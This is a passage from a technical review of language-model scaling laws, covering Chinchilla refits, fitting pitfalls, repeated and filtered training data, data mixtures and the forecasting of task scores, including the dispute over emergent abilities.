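| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original search stopped too soon because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the value small enough to trigger the algorithm's stopping rule. A lead author later confirmed this.

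The same fault explains the very narrow interval for the direct fit. On each random sample of the data, the search stopped before the constants had moved far from their starting values, so the estimates differed little between samples. The refit's 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the original. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

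The main text of the original paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

With the new constants, the direct fit agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted drop in loss from training Chinchilla on ten times as many tokens is also smaller, at 0.043 instead of 0.068 with the published constants. The standard error on B is large, but the predictions are more certain than the individual constants because a higher B with a higher β gives nearly the same curve over the tested range.

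Another check supports the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by the models' listed dimensions. They refitted the equation with three versions of the parameter counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. The exponents also barely changed when they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor. But adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to 40 million, moved α to between 0.20 and 0.48, because a fixed number is a larger share of a small model's count. Leaving out embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

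### Runs that all share one ratio

A direct fit can also fail because of which models the researchers chose to train. Suppose a developer gives every model 16 tokens per parameter. Two candidate equations have the same floor and exponents of 0.25 for both parameters and tokens. Equation P has A = 40 and B = 20, so it attributes most of the excess loss to model size. Equation Q has A = 10 and B = 80 and attributes most of it to data. They predict the following excess losses:

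| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Equation P | Equation Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 billion | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 billion | 25.6 billion | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25.6 billion | 410 billion | 16 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 million | 25.6 billion | 256 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Runs at 16 tokens per parameter cannot distinguish these equations, however many there are. At that ratio D^0.25 is always twice N^0.25, so the runs determine only A + B/2, which is 50 in both equations. But training the smallest model on 16 times more data would reduce its excess loss by 10% under P and by 40% under Q.

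In practice the two exponents usually differ slightly, but *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small difference is of little help in telling the effects apart. Each time the gap between the exponents halves, a standard measure of how strongly noise affects A and B roughly quadruples.

They also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One set used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 dataset sizes. They fitted four equations to each set and used the fits to predict the same runs, which had been left out of the fitting. The grid gave better predictions in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, though the comparisons were far from independent because they reused the same trained models. On text from Wikipedia, the narrow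 set implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, where C is training compute, and the grid implied C^0.68. The second figure is also doubtful, because that fit put the loss floor at zero.

The advantage is less clear for larger models. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from 984 fully trained public runs, the grid-like subsets did better in only 47% of comparisons, though none of the other subsets used just one ratio of tokens to parameters. Of the 24 published studies whose designs they could reconstruct, 11 passed their test for sufficient variety, including Hoffmann and colleagues' study. For a small study, they suggest splitting the runs evenly between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

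Training runs that share one ratio of data to model size can predict the loss of a larger run at the same ratio. According to *Skaling*, frontier developers rely almost entirely on such laws, which predict loss from compute alone. These forecasts can be accurate, as Reflection AI's was for Beam, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from data and how much from model size.

### Missing details in published studies

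Readers often can't check for these problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li et al.) surveyed 51 papers and found that only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided scores or trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. According to the survey, most did not meaningfully validate their scaling law.

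Li and colleagues then tested how much the missing details matter. They refitted scaling laws to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, Porian and colleagues' runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time. Every choice they examined affected the result. The estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters at large budgets depended largely on the range of ratios in the data. It was below 18 when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22.

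The fitted constants also depended on where the search started. On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, a search that began at the published constants ended very close to them, while a search from the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replication that starts from the published constants may therefore seem to confirm them even if a better fit exists.

### Predicting larger runs

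A scaling law's close fit to the runs used to derive it is weak evidence for the law. In experiments by Kricheli and colleagues, the law fitted to the narrow set of ratios explained 98.5% of the variation in loss across its own runs, compared with 95.3% for the law fitted to the grid. On held-out runs, the grid law did better, explaining 93.2% of the variation compared with 83.7% for the narrow-set law.

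The best test of a scaling law is whether it predicts the results of runs larger than any used to fit it. Holding out runs at random makes the test too easy, because very similar runs remain in the fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) instead holds out whole groups of runs, so that no held-out model size or dataset size appears in the fit. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher supported the recommended split of compute between model size and training data, but two large runs give little evidence about how accurately the equation predicts loss.

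The published Chinchilla equation predicts that training Chinchilla on ten times more data would lower its loss by 3.6%, so a 2.5% error in a scaling law's predicted loss can hide most of that effect.

The Chinchilla equation tends to be least accurate for small models trained on a lot of data and large models trained on little. It adds separate terms for size and data, so it predicts that a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the runs that *Skaling* analysed, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate reductions.

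Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models to develop an alternative called Farseer:

L = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁)).

The first term depends only on model size. The second is a power law in data whose coefficient and exponent both vary with model size. To fit the nine constants, the team first measured how much the loss fell at each model size when the data increased by a factor of 1.41. The first term cancels out of these differences, so the team could fit the second term by itself and then work out the remaining constants.

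On held-out runs, Farseer had an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla equation. Its error was 0.47% for the largest model, which had 25.1 billion parameters. Predictions were more accurate when the extrapolation was shorter. For models with 6.4 billion parameters, the error was 0.60% when the fit used models up to 1.9 billion parameters, and 0.06% when it used models up to 5.4 billion. Farseer has no fixed minimum loss. With the fitted constants, its predicted loss would approach zero for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, which is impossible for real text. The equation can therefore describe loss over a range of model sizes, but not the limit that loss approaches.

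*Skaling*, from researchers at Meta, proposes a smaller change:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. Any other value makes the benefit of more data depend on model size. The Meta team fitted all three equations with the same algorithm, on 404 runs from the Farseer project and 134 of their own, and measured the average error on larger held-out runs:

| Runs | What is larger than in the fit | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
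|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer project | Model | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer project | Data | 1.98% | 4.13% | 0.88% |
| Farseer project | Both | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Meta | Model | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
| Meta | Data | 1.44% | 4.45% | 0.58% |
| Meta | Both | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

Farseer's advantage over Chinchilla mostly disappears in this comparison. The fitting method may be the reason, because Farseer's nine constants are hard to estimate all at once and its errors varied widely between repeated fits. However, *Practical Scaling Laws* reproduced Farseer's accurate predictions at much higher compute. The hardest tests used only seven held-out runs from the Farseer project and three from Meta, and both teams found their own equation to be the best.

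The extra exponent k has some independent support. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same form to runs of two network designs, at ratios from 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter, and found that k improved the fit. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of held-out runs, because adding a constant can hardly make a fit worse.

A better equation can also reduce the compute the experiments need. The Meta team fitted the equations using only small models trained on varying amounts of data and larger models trained on very little data. On the Farseer runs, this took about a tenth of the compute. When both model and data were larger than in the fit, Skaling's error was 1.5%, while Chinchilla's rose to 9.8%.

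Equations that predict similar losses can imply very different ratios of tokens to parameters. At frontier levels of compute, the best ratio according to *Skaling* differs by a factor of 100 from the one given by the team's Chinchilla fit. There may also be patterns that none of these equations captures. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a neural network and another flexible method nearly halved the Chinchilla equation's squared error on held-out Chinchilla runs. However, neither method produces interpretable constants.

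### A checklist for published scaling laws

- How many runs are behind the law, and how far beyond the largest one does the prediction go?
- Do the runs cover a wide range of tokens per parameter, or only values close to the recommended ratio?
- Does the paper explain how it counts parameters and compute, including embeddings and the last layer?
- Did the researchers adjust the learning rate and batch size to suit each run?
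- Did the fit start from many different points, and does a second method give a similar answer?
- Are the confidence intervals believable for that number of runs?
- Did the researchers predict larger held-out runs, and was the error smaller than the effect they want to measure?
- Are the individual losses and the fitting code public?

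## Training data that is repeated, filtered or generated

The Chinchilla equation uses the total number of tokens a model is trained on, including repeats, so it gives the same result for ten passes over one book as for one pass over ten books of the same length. This mattered little while developers had more text than compute to train on it, but many now repeat some of their text, as Reflection AI did for Beam.

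*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will be roughly as large as the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier estimate from Villalobos's team that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The two estimates are hard to compare because the earlier one covers only high-quality English text and the later one covers all public text.

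The supply of good text limits training more than the supply of text overall. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that raw text is abundant, but developers discard much of it and repeat the best parts. Collections of specialised text, such as mathematics or code, are often orders of magnitude smaller than the amount a developer has the compute to process.

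### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the same text is worth a fixed percentage less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives an effective number of tokens, D′, which replaces D in the Chinchilla equation:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes), and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. When R is much smaller than R*, D′ is close to the total number of tokens read. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*).

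They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and fitted the equation to 182 of the runs, which gave an R* of 15.4. For a collection of 100 billion distinct tokens, this implies:

| Pass | Value of this pass compared with fresh text | Tokens read so far | Effective tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 2nd | 97% | 200 billion | 197 billion |
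| 4th | 85% | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16th | 39% | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 40th | 8% | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |

However many passes follow, the effective number of tokens never exceeds 1.64 trillion.

The top rows have good direct support. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The value of the 40th pass is much less certain. The equation can't describe a loss that rises with repetition, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra passes or parameters had made the model worse. They also found that the equation greatly underestimated the loss of some models trained for 44 passes, so late passes can make a model worse.

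R* also depends on how developers train the model. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same equation to their own training runs and got an R* of 7.8, which lowers the value of the 4th pass to 72% and the value of the 40th to less than 1%.

### When repetition makes a model worse

A model overfits when it learns details of its training text that don't help it predict new text. Three papers from 2026 build this into a scaling law: the one by Lovelace and colleagues, *Practical Scaling Laws*, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026). Their experiments measured different things:

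| Study | Models | Data | Loss that the law predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion parameters | 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, up to 16 passes | Loss at the end of training |
| *Practical Scaling Laws* | Small image, physics and language models, plus five published sets of language-model runs | Varies | Lowest loss at any point in training |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 100 to 400 million distinct tokens | Loss after tuning the number of passes and other settings for each case |

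Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. With the fitted constants, taking a model with 400 million parameters and 400 million distinct training tokens from 4 passes to 16 lowers the data term by 0.26 but raises the penalty by 0.28, so the extra compute makes the model slightly worse. This version explained 95% of the variation in loss across the multi-pass runs, while the effective-data equation explained 58%. A version with four constants instead of one explained 99%, and its penalty grows faster than the number of repeats.

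*Practical Scaling Laws* uses a different equation:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the predicted loss always lies between L₀ and the floor E. The three parts of h represent too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. The overfitting part doesn't depend on the number of passes, because the law predicts the lowest loss reached during training and a developer can stop training at that point.

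This equation was the most accurate in 16 of 18 tests on runs with more compute or more data than the runs used to fit it. On the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, its typical error at higher compute was about 6%, compared with 8% for their own equation. But one of the two tests in which it was not the most accurate was the paper's only new language-model experiment, on TinyStories, where its error was about 18%, compared with 8% for the effective-data equation.

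Xu and colleagues propose a law called SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The law has the same form as the *Skaling* equation, but it uses the number of distinct tokens instead of the number of tokens read, and its exponents are tied together. It leaves out the number of passes because the researchers chose the best number for each model. They fitted the law to models trained on up to 300 million distinct tokens and used it to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla equation and 0.033 for the effective-data equation.

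In all three laws, a shortage of distinct text hurts large models more than small ones, an effect the Chinchilla equation can't represent. The laws differ on whether a model can be too large for its data. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, the best achievable loss starts to rise beyond a certain model size. In SoftQ it never does, and the measurements behind that law are consistent with this. With 100 million distinct tokens and tuned settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of 3.35, compared with 3.42 for one with 257 million. In the law of Lovelace and colleagues, the penalty also rises with model size, but it disappears if the model makes only one pass over the data.

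### Regularisation

Much of this disagreement comes from regularisation, which means training methods that discourage memorising. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting constant P by about 70%. In the example above, going from 4 passes to 16 would then lower the loss by 0.11 instead of raising it.

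However, strong weight decay raises the loss of models trained on their data only once. With 250 million distinct tokens, their law predicted that strong decay would give a lower loss than standard decay only above 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. In training runs at 10¹⁹ operations, the loss was 3.01 with strong decay and 3.14 with standard decay, each with the model size and number of passes that the law predicted would be best.

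Xu and colleagues found an even larger effect. A 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million distinct tokens had a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay, and 3.42 after they tuned weight decay along with the learning rate and the number of passes. They then added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token from a copy of the text with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of their largest model by another 0.03, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The second task increases the compute for each training step, so it suits developers who have enough processors but too little text.

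These results limit how widely any constant for repetition applies. A law fitted to weakly regularised models will overestimate the harm from repeating data in strongly regularised ones.

### Larger models or more passes

A developer with a fixed collection of text can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more passes over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting slightly more of the extra compute into passes than into model size, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes once compute is high enough.

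Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants E, A, B, α and β, which the earlier team had taken from a fit to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. Those values explained only 71% of the variation in loss among their own 29 single-pass runs, compared with 99% after refitting. The refitted values shift the best allocation towards larger models.

Each team also tested its advice by training models. With 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, Muennighoff and colleagues got a lower loss from a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla equation suggested. Lovelace and colleagues used 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

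| Law that chose the model | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Additive penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Both results can be right because the test conditions were so different. The smaller model in the first test was trained on roughly 37 tokens per parameter, compared with 0.7 for the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the second.

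*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) explains several other conflicts of this kind. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with a model of the same size that had read the same total number of tokens, all of them fresh. The extra loss from repetition was almost proportional to R × N/U, the same quantity as in the simplest penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The effect of repetition on larger models therefore depends on whether they also get more text. With 1 billion distinct tokens for every model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 at every size.

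They also measured after how many passes repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. It was four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for models trained on 300, so overtrained models tolerate more repetition. These models were trained without weight decay, and regularised ones might tolerate still more.

### Repeating code and small collections

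The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained models on 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, taken either from the web or from code on GitHub. After 12 passes, the models trained on web text still had a lower loss than after one pass, but the loss of those trained on code had risen by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte (loss per byte of text, in base-2 logarithms). Across seven sources, heavy repetition did more harm when the mix of tokens was less varied, and code was the least varied.

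Most developers repeat some sources more than others, which is how a small specialised collection can make up a noticeable share of training. Chai and Xiong tested the effect of repetition by drawing half of the training tokens from a subset that they repeated several times. Two passes over the subset raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Eight passes raised it by 0.03 for the smallest models and slightly less for the largest, on both web text and code. Repeating each block of text many times in a row, instead of returning to it on each pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

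### Filtering

Filtering improves the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so the developer has to repeat it sooner. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this trade-off by training 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens each. One filter kept the quarter of the text that was most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia. Training on that quarter for almost two passes improved the average score on 19 language tasks. Removing passages with duplicated text and training on the rest for four passes did not improve the score. The researchers recommend using filters mainly on noisy collections.

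Filtering can change both the constants and the exponents of a scaling law. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered web collection, and compared the results with those from the broader FineWeb:

| Constant | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.300 | 0.362 |
| Exponent for tokens, β | 0.427 | 0.459 |
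| Overfitting penalty, P | 0.0231 | 0.0218 |

The lower floor probably means that filtered text is easier to predict, so it isn't evidence of a better model. The higher exponents mean that loss falls slightly faster with scale. Doubling the data removes 27% of the data term instead of 26%, and doubling the parameters removes 22% of the size term instead of 19%. Some of these differences may be noise in the fits. The penalty for repetition hardly changed.

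The best selection of data depends on the task and the budget, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about fine-tuning.

### Mixing sources

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's ordinary training text with Python code and saw no drop in its average score on language tasks. They suggest that doubling a text collection by adding code, then training on the result for four passes, should work about as well for those tasks as having eight times the original amount of distinct text.

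In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured such effects across 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They divided each model's training data into eight domains, including code, mathematics, science and books, and used 11 benchmarks. In their scaling law, each domain raises or lowers the data exponent for each benchmark, so the mixture changes how fast a model improves with more data.

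The mixture mattered most for programming. Parameters and total tokens alone explained 41% of the variation on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 20% on a similar test called MBPP. Including the mixture raised these figures to 92% and 88%. Mathematics and code sped up improvement on these tests, while books and encyclopedias slowed it.

In one comparison on HumanEval, the exponent for data was 0.45 with the full training mixture and 0.18 without code. Ten times as much data would cut the data term by 65% with the full mixture and by 34% without code. This is evidence against the idea in *Neural Scaling Universality* that exponents hardly depend on the data, at least for scores on specialised tasks.

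Hamidieh and colleagues also looked for pairs of domains that help more together than separately. The strongest pairs were code with science and code with mathematics. But adding pairs to the law raised the share of variation it explained on a typical benchmark only from 90.6% to 91.2%, so the evidence for pair effects is weaker than for the effects of single domains.

To check that the mixture itself caused these differences, Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models with 30 and 150 million parameters on the mixtures their law predicted would be best and worst for each of three benchmarks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. On HumanEval, the larger model had a loss of 0.72 bits per byte with the best mixture, 0.87 with equal shares of every domain and 1.06 with the worst.

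The law was less reliable when its choices were compared with the equal mixture. For the smaller model, the predicted best mixture for following instructions did worse than the equal mixture, and for the larger model, the predicted worst mixture for school mathematics did better than the equal mixture.

None of the eight domains was security text, and none of the benchmarks tested security skills. If the mixture affects security tasks as it does programming tasks, two models with the same size and number of training tokens could improve on security tasks at quite different rates.

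### Text written by models

Developers can also generate training text with a model. Villalobos and colleagues list this as one way progress could continue after human text runs out, along with learning from fields where data is plentiful and using data more efficiently. For example, a model can rewrite existing documents. Xu and colleagues cite work by Kim and others in which adding more rewritten versions lowered the loss on web text.

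A simpler experiment by Chai and Xiong suggests that such variation helps mainly by making heavy repetition less harmful. They split the same text into different tokens on each training pass, which gave the model new sequences but no new information. With up to four passes, this raised the loss slightly. With 16 passes, it lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per byte and removed about three quarters of the damage from going beyond four passes.

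A model that rewrites a document may also add knowledge of its own. But it can't add a fact that neither it nor the document contains, and it may introduce mistakes. Code is easier to check than prose, since a developer can run generated programs and discard those that fail.

None of the laws above has a term for generated text. To estimate its value, researchers would need to train one model on generated text and others on increasing amounts of fresh text, then find how much fresh text gives the same loss. Chai and Xiong made this kind of comparison for repeated tokens.

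## From lower loss to higher task scores

Lowering a model's loss usually raises its scores on tasks such as answering exam questions or writing programs. The size of the gain varies by task, so predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what it can do.

### Forecasts that go through loss

A two-stage forecast predicts a larger model's loss from its training compute, then converts that loss into a task score. Meta forecast Llama 3's results on multiple-choice tests this way, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Meta used the loss on the correct answers to the test questions rather than the average loss on ordinary text.

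For the second stage, researchers often fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. Suppose a test offers four answers to each question, so b is 25%, and suppose a is 70%, L₀ is 2.2 and k is 8:

| Loss | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
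|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 28% | |
| 2.4 | 37% | 9 points |
| 2.2 | 60% | 23 points |
| 2.0 | 83% | 23 points |
| 1.8 | 92% | 9 points |

Each 0.2 drop in loss raises the score much more in the middle of the range than at either end. A developer whose small models all score close to 25% therefore can't tell at what loss scores will start to rise quickly. Errors in the predicted loss also matter most in the middle, where an error of 0.03 changes the predicted score by about 4 points.

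The method assumes that models with the same loss get the same score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies in which this roughly held, even across models that differed in size or number of training tokens. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), it also holds across changes in network design and even in the tokenizer, as long as the training data stays the same. It is less dependable when the training data changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance. Differences in the training mixture, like those Hamidieh and colleagues studied, are one possible reason.

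### Forecasts straight from compute

Krajewski's team, at Apple, skipped loss and fitted scores to training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose −log Q is 4 for a small model and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Q then rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%, so this power law also produces an S-shaped curve.

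The team ran 130 training experiments on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations at 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

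In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for a two-stage forecast using a logistic conversion and 4.4 for one using a straight line. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors, because converting loss to accuracy amplifies any mistake in the predicted loss.

A second version brings in training data explicitly:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

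This is the Chinchilla equation without its floor, because a perfect score is possible in principle. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the largest budgets and the highest token-to-parameter ratio (160).

These are good forecasts, but they extrapolate only a fairly short distance. The team left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing because the results were too noisy, so the law can't predict when a model will first do better than guessing on a task. The law also depends on the training mixture. When the team switched to C4, a collection of web text, the models' scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing across the range of compute tested.

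### The dispute over sudden jumps

Forecasting is hardest for tasks on which small models fail completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

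One of their examples also shows the danger of drawing conclusions from a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the network design or the training method. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that sudden jumps in task scores come from how researchers score the tasks. If a task has many steps and only a perfect result counts, steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden new ability.

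Suppose a task has 30 steps, all equally hard, and one failure ruins the attempt. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance that a step fails:

| Relative compute | Chance that a step fails | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 8.6 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 14.9 | 21% |
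| 10,000 | 2.5% | 20.8 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 24.8 | 69% |

The last column is the chance of success on one step raised to the 30th power. A 5% chance of failure per step, for example, gives 0.95³⁰, or 21%. On a test with 50 such tasks, the first two models would very probably score zero, the third would complete about two tasks and the fourth about eleven. A researcher who saw only these scores would report a jump between the second model and the fourth, but one who counted completed steps would see progress from the start and could forecast the later scores.

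In this example, the smallest model already succeeds on 60% of single steps, but a model needs roughly 40,000 times as much compute to succeed on 60% of the full tasks. Similarly, if single steps follow the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, a 30-step task follows it too, with the same α and an A 30 times higher. The S-shaped curve keeps its shape but moves to higher compute.

On real tasks, a model may notice and correct a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies. If one step is much harder than the rest, the result depends mainly on that step. Attacks on cyber ranges have many dependent steps, so both effects may also influence security scores.

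Schaeffer's team tested the explanation by changing how they scored existing tasks. Quanta Magazine reports that in addition problems, larger models got more and more of the digits right, even where the share of fully correct answers had seemed to jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their emergent tasks, loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to guessing.

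They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, though, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model picks one answer and there are no steps to multiply. Later evidence supports this doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test with two continuous measures, one of them the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Both measures still began to improve only after training loss had fallen below a certain threshold.

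The statistic behind the sceptical view can also miss large jumps. Schaeffer's team searched a large set of benchmarks for jumps using an emergence score, and found few. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump under the team's criteria.

The scoring explanation works well for arithmetic and other tasks with many steps, and it gives researchers a practical way to see progress earlier. Some thresholds remain, though, and the jump in complete successes still matters because an exploit is useful only if it works.

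### How many tasks scale predictably

To find out how common irregular scaling is, Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others, who had trained models on several text collections, and plotted each task's score against the models' loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or shot up after a long flat stretch.

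A task with a steep S-shaped curve counts as irregular here, because results from the flat part of the curve are little help in predicting the rest. So the 39% is not the share of tasks on which better models do better.

Some trends also changed with the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when Lourie's team measured loss on C4. When the team measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to get much better scores than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

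Ten tasks also appeared in a second study, and scores on three of them followed different patterns in the two studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which gave the models more answers to choose from. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models it tested had too narrow a range of losses.

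The direct law from Krajewski and colleagues at Apple is the main challenge to the result from Lourie's team, but the two results are compatible. The Apple team kept the training mixture and method fixed, chose twelve widely used benchmarks, and fitted only models that scored clearly above chance. Lourie's team included many less common tasks and models too weak to do them. A forecast can work well in the first setting and fail in the second, and a new security benchmark may be closer to the second.

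The New York University group behind the 39% figure has since tried a more flexible method, training a small neural network to forecast the scores of other models (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). The network predicts a model's scores for the last four-fifths of a training run from the scores in the first fifth and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss.

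The logistic curves did about four times worse on new model families than on new runs of familiar models. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of their network that received only average probabilities, and it made larger errors than the full version. Two models with the same average can differ in which tokens they predict well, and that difference helps forecast their scores. However, forecasting the rest of a run that is one fifth complete is easier than forecasting a larger model's scores before training starts.

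### Forecasts from existing models

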